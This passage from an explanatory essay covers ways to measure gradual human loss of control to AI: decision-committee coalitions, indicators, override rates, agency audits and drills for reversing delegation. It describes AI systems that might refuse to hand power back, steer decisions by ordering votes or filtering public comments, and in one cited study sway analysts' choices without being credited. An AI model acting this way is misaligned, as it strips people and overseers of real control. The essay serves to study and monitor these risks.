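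If the committee also chose its own members, people could vote the AI systems off it until the third one joined. After that, they would need an AI's vote. Boudreaux told RAND that the loss could be irreversible partly for this reason, since AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back. He added that people might lack the skills to take over and that removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. A count of coalitions would not reveal either problem. It could also exaggerate the loss if a parliament could still dissolve the committee and undo the change.

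The table combines two of the three pathways by which Moon and Boudreaux think AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, while in AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. Either can happen without the other. If the committee shrank from five people to three and no AI joined, its three minimal coalitions of two people each would all be human, but fewer people would have a say. If it kept its five people and added AI members, people would keep an all-human coalition until the fifth AI system joined. In the third pathway, AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

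In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so every decision needs the agreement of the same participants and nobody else. Social choice theorists call such a group an oligarchy, or a dictator if it has only one member. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as the point of irreversibility and suggest that institutions monitor how far they are from it.

### Unanimity, copies and vetoes

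A single minimal coalition does not always mean that people have lost control. If a committee of five people must decide unanimously, its only decisive coalition is all five members, and no AI system has any say. Conversely, five AI systems that decide by majority have ten minimal coalitions, but no person has a vote. RAND's summary of the report defines the end state by the number of coalitions and does not discuss unanimity. The composition metric distinguishes these cases because the first committee's coalition contains only people and the second's contain none. A definition of the endpoint for humanity would therefore need to specify the coalitions' composition as well as their number.

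The number of minimal coalitions also depends on what counts as one participant. Suppose a committee has two people and three copies of the same AI model, which always vote alike. Counting the copies as separate members gives ten minimal coalitions, while counting them as one member with three votes gives only one, the model alone, which is the end state that Moon and Boudreaux describe. An organisation chart would not show which count was right, because that depends on whether the copies would ever disagree.

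Unanimity raises another problem because it gives every member a veto. If four people and one AI system must all agree, the people can block any new proposal but cannot change anything without the AI's consent. This would protect them from a sudden bad decision but not from a slow drift already under way. One person on a committee with four AI systems would be in the same position. A useful measure would therefore record separately whether people can stop a change and whether they can make one.

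### An adviser without a vote

An AI system may control a group's agenda without having a seat in the group. Suppose three people must decide whether a hospital should keep, limit or remove an AI system. Ana ranks the options keep, limit, remove. Ben ranks them limit, remove, keep, and Cai ranks them remove, keep, limit. By two votes to one, they prefer keeping the system to limiting it, limiting it to removing it, and removing it to keeping it.

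If the members vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes determines the result. If they first choose between limiting and removing, limiting wins and then loses to keeping. If they first choose between keeping and limiting, keeping wins and then loses to removing. An AI assistant that only scheduled the votes could get any of the three outcomes, even though humans would cast every vote and make up every minimal coalition. This works only if the members' preferences form a cycle and they vote sincerely. Leaving an option out altogether is simpler and more reliable.

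Moon and Boudreaux deal with this by treating agenda control as a separate pathway, and they recommend benchmarks that measure when AI systems shape the alternatives people see. One could also include agenda control in the count by treating a filter as a member. If a proposal needs approval from three of five people and must also pass an AI filter, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but each has the filter as a fourth member, so none is all human.

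According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, American agencies use AI tools to sort and categorise public comments on proposed rules. Such a tool mainly saves officials time if they regularly search the original comments, but it can effectively block complaints from reaching them if they see only its categories. The software and the officials' formal powers could be identical in both cases, so an assessor would have to watch how the officials work.

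### Indicators and their current values

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a set of simpler indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The best-measured is labour's share of income. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for nonfarm businesses, it was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But it had been falling since around 2000, long before AI could do much office work. Kulveit and colleagues also want three measures that national accounts do not report: AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems; and the amount AI systems spend without supervision.

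For culture, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking how much widely consumed content AI produces. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new English-language articles on the web, but that people had written most of the articles in Google's search results. The amount of AI writing published is therefore a poor guide to how much of it people read.

"Gradual Disempowerment" includes the complexity of legislation among its political indicators, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. A crude measure is the length of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the rules of American federal agencies. In 1975 it had about 71,000 pages, already more than most citizens could have read, and by 2020 it had grown to more than 180,000, almost entirely without AI.

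Some indicators may improve while what they measure gets worse. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) discusses public comments written with AI. Officials have often taken a long, well-argued comment as a sign that its author cares and knows about the subject, but that sign becomes unreliable when anybody can produce such a comment in a minute. The number and quality of comments might rise, and an agency that used them to measure participation would report success while learning less about what people wanted. This could happen even if every comment were honest and harmless on its own.

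These indicators could show whether human influence is declining, but none has a value that marks the threshold. For example, a society where labour earned 20% of income might still have a parliament able to change that, while one where it earned 50% might not.

### Override rates and agency audits

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI systems handle. Override rates are easy to collect but ambiguous. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 10% of cases and officials catch 80% of them, so they override it in 8% of cases. If the rate falls to 1.6%, the AI may now be wrong in only 2% of cases, with officials as alert as before. Or the AI may be no better, and officials may now catch only 16% of its mistakes. Planting known mistakes would help distinguish these explanations by measuring what share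 of them officials catch.

The second explanation is plausible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of AI systems degrades the abilities people need to oversee them. An office could therefore keep the same people, with the same powers, while their oversight steadily worsened.

Many important decisions have no known right answer, so nobody can plant a mistake in them. To measure influence in such cases, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to study data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to expand or discontinue a programme. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option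 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* adds that the task concerned an invented advice programme for farms. Analysts who had already expressed a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

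The coin flips showed that an option's chance of being chosen changed by 72 percentage points depending on whether the agent favoured it. A manager might have missed this influence in the override log, where analysts rejected the agent's preference 14% of the time and could have seemed healthily independent. The coin-flip comparison comes close to measuring effective control directly because only the AI's advice differs. It does not show that the analysts had lost the ability to decide for themselves. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts lost little by agreeing with the agent, and they might have resisted a bad suggestion. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was also weaker and not statistically significant.

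Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) studies the company's own agent. The paper presents the study as a test of the common assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to AI.

Experiments like this could become part of the "agency audits" that Boudreaux and his colleagues were still developing in June 2026. He wants governments, companies and researchers to use them to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as they already assess whether it could help with cyberattacks. But a model's influence also depends on how people use it. The same system could be one of several advisers in one ministry and make nearly every decision in another, so auditors would need to check it before release and again in the places that adopted it.

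### Warning signs before a tipping point

If a society showed a general warning sign before it lost the ability to recover, researchers could look for that sign without understanding every part of the society. Some systems show such signs near a tipping point, where a small further change causes a large, self-sustaining shift. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes one called critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as it loses stability. For example, a lake close to turning permanently murky may take longer to clear after each storm.

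A simple equation shows what to look for. Let *x* be a system's distance from its normal state, and suppose that each year

*x*(next year) = *a* × *x*(this year) + a random shock

The system undoes half of any disturbance within a year if *a* is 0.5, but only 5% if *a* is 0.95. If the shocks have a typical size of *s*, the system's typical distance from normal is *s*/√(1 − *a*²), which is about 1.2*s* when *a* is 0.5 and 3.2*s* when *a* is 0.95. As *a* approaches 1, each year's value becomes more like the last and the swings grow larger. Statisticians can detect both changes from past data alone.

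For a society, *x* might be the backlog of appeals after a surge, or the number of decisions still in force after a court has ruled against them. If a benefits office once needed two months to clear such a backlog and now needs a year, the slowdown would be worth investigating.

Larger swings and slower recovery do not prove that a threshold is approaching. Larger shocks also cause larger swings, even if the system recovers just as quickly. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) showed that slowing down can also precede gradual, reversible changes. Suppose one in twenty institutions is near a tipping point, and a test detects 80% of those but also gives a false alarm for 20% of the others. Only about 17% of its alarms would be correct.

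The test would also miss some dangers. A sudden shock can push a stable system past its threshold before it shows any slowing. In the toy model of harm and capacity described earlier, a society's margin grows or shrinks at the same proportional rate however close it is to the threshold, so there would be no slowing to detect. Data are also scarce. Ecologists can take daily readings from a lake, but a country holds elections only every few years. Even with 30 yearly observations, the estimate of *a* has a standard error of about 0.1, which makes it hard to tell 0.8 from 0.9.

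It is also unclear whether the loss of human influence has a tipping point. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives one reason it might. In the paper's model, people need both their community's shared general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation to make good decisions. People who make the effort to learn also add to the shared knowledge. If AI agents give them good enough advice, they have less reason to make that effort, and the shared knowledge shrinks. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, explains that modestly accurate AI can leave people better off while very accurate AI does more harm than good, and that a community's shared knowledge has a critical threshold.

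*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) also finds a threshold, using a model in which people learn by practising and forget what they leave to AI. The paper calibrates the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. These models suggest measuring shared knowledge and practised skill, but neither can show how much of them a society needs to change its institutions.

### Taking a function back

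The most direct way to find out whether people can reverse a delegation to AI is to have them do it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require maintaining the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. In a reversal test, people would take a function back from AI for a while and record how long this took, what it cost and how well they did the work.

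Several of the studies described earlier contain part of such a test. Pedersen and colleagues measured how well 13 Norwegian doctors performed colonoscopies after they stopped using AI, and participants in the experiment on fractions lost their AI assistant without warning. The trial of analysts also provides a little evidence, because 11 further participants chose to work without an agent. Mediafax reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and that six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who had an agent. The 11 were less experienced on average, so AI may not explain the difference. A proper test would have randomly chosen some of the agent's regular users to do their next analysis without it.

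Organisations have also had to work without ordinary computer systems when they hadn't planned to. In May 2021 criminals encrypted much of the Irish health service's computer network, and the service shut down its systems to contain the damage. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and restoring the systems took about four months. The hospitals were able to keep going for a time without their usual software, but they were waiting to get it back, which is easier than running a hospital that way for good.

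The length of a test therefore matters. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI to decide the 10,000 claims it receives each week. It withdraws the AI, and its staff decide 3,000 claims in the first week. If the agency can recruit and train people fast enough to raise that number by 500 every week, it will keep up with new claims by the fifteenth week, with a backlog of 52,500, or a little over five weeks' worth. But if most of the people who could train new staff have left, the number might rise by only 100 every week. The agency would then not keep up with new claims until the seventy-first week, and the backlog would reach 248,500, or about 25 weeks' worth.

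A one-week drill would give the same result for both agencies. Only a longer one would show that the first could probably manage while the second would leave people without money for months. The numbers are invented, but the same problem could arise in any service that people cannot do without while it recovers. Testers would also need to check the quality of decisions, since an agency could clear its backlog quickly by approving or refusing everything.

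People can be in control without doing everything by hand. The council described earlier, for example, could replace its town's water software. Testers could therefore ask people to switch suppliers, or to give the AI a different objective and check whether the results change as intended. Changing the objective would often take fewer resources than a manual takeover and would be better evidence of people's ability to change course. But if every available AI came from the same few companies, switching between them would be weak evidence that people could manage without those companies.

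### What a pass or a failure would show

A passed drill is strong evidence only that the people involved could take back that function at that time and under those conditions. If they knew about the drill months in advance, they may have prepared in ways they could not in an emergency. If the AI was still available in case something went wrong, they may have taken risks they would otherwise have avoided. If the AI's owner cooperated, the drill did not test what would happen if the owner refused.

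A failed drill does not by itself show that an ability is permanently lost. People who fail at first may succeed after a month's practice. If a benefits agency failed its test, the government could pay every claimant a flat sum to keep them from destitution while new staff learned to decide claims. To show that the loss was permanent, testers would have to rule out every such route to recovery.

Repeated failures are more informative than a single one, especially if people had more money, time and training at each attempt. Failing every time for the same reason would be particularly worrying, for example if only the AI's supplier knew how the records were organised. Even then, the failures might show only that people needed the supplier's help, which a law could require it to give.

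Drills also make people better at taking a function back, so the results would overstate how well offices that have never had a drill could do it. An inspector who wanted to know the state of a whole ministry would have to choose offices at random and give them little notice.

### From one office to a whole society

Electricity grids illustrate how a system can fail even if its parts succeed when tested separately. After a total blackout, most power stations need outside electricity to restart. A few "black-start" generators can start without it and supply the others, and American rules require testing each one at least once every three years. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when the grid came within minutes of collapsing, 82% of the state's 28 black-start units had an outage, reduced output or a failed start at some point. A unit can pass its test in mild weather and still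 fail in a freeze that also disables the others.

AI could create a similar weakness if many institutions used the same model and lost the same skills. Suppose a society needs 20 functions at once to change course, and people have a 95% chance of restoring each. If the chances are independent, people have only about a 36% chance of restoring all 20. If the functions fail for shared reasons, this estimate could be much too high or much too low.

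Separate drills can also count the same resources more than once. Ten ministries might each pass by calling on the same 200 retired specialists, who could help any one of them but not all ten at once. A hospital might schedule its own operations without AI but still rely on AI-run power and payments systems. And a company that could return to human management might still go bankrupt if its competitors did not do the same, as the hammer-factory owner would.

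Local drills could also underestimate a society's ability to recover. A town that fails its drill may recover with help from its neighbours, so a society may be more capable than its weakest parts. The society's recovery would depend on whether enough capable places remained and could reach the others in time.

Most drills also begin with an order from someone who has already decided that people should take over. In a real correction, people would first have to notice the problem, judge it bad and agree to act. Simulation games can test some of these steps. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, business leaders and others discussed how to respond to economic disruption from advanced AI. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond.

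RAND ran seven more games on the same platform, this time about a foreign campaign that exploited unrest over AI. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act, and the games revealed serious gaps in coordination between federal and state governments. State and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The games lasted only two hours and no one had to carry out a decision, so they tested what players expected to go wrong rather than what would. But they did include the stage of reaching agreement, which a successful drill in a single office leaves out.

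A national test could combine the two methods. Parliament might pick a function by lot, debate whether to take it back from AI, vote, and then carry out the decision in several regions at once. This would be expensive and sometimes harmful, and critics would reasonably say that the information gained would not justify a mistake in the electricity supply. The test might start with functions that people could do badly for a month without much damage, such as issuing parking permits, but success with those would be weak evidence about electricity.

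### Why the threshold may have no exact date

Suppose a country passes a broad set of drills in 2030 and again in 2032, then fails in 2034. In 2036 it spends a year trying to rebuild its abilities and fails again. The successes show that it probably still had the tested abilities in 2032. The failure in 2034 shows only that it could no longer use them right away, and the failure in 2036 suggests that rebuilding them is very hard. The country could have crossed the threshold of permanent loss between 2032 and 2036, or it may not have crossed it yet if someone finds a better plan. It could also have crossed it before 2032 if the drills left out an ability needed for a real correction.

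More frequent drills would narrow this range but could not reduce it to a single point. Whether a society can recover depends partly on what other countries do, which leaders it has and how much hardship its people would accept. If chance affects the outcome, the probability of recovery may fall from 90% to 50% and then to 10% without recovery becoming impossible at any single moment. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this by expressing a society's prospects as a probability. Historians have similar difficulty identifying when Awadh could no longer recover, even though they know the outcome.

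People can set a limit without knowing exactly where the threshold is. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation for areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. RAND's report on the economic games recommends emergency fiscal measures that governments approve in advance and activate when job losses reach a set level. A government could similarly announce a rule that any agency that fails two drills in a row must stop handing more work to AI until it passes one. The rule would help only if the agency could still pass a drill after the pause, so it should first apply to functions that people have recently shown they can take back.
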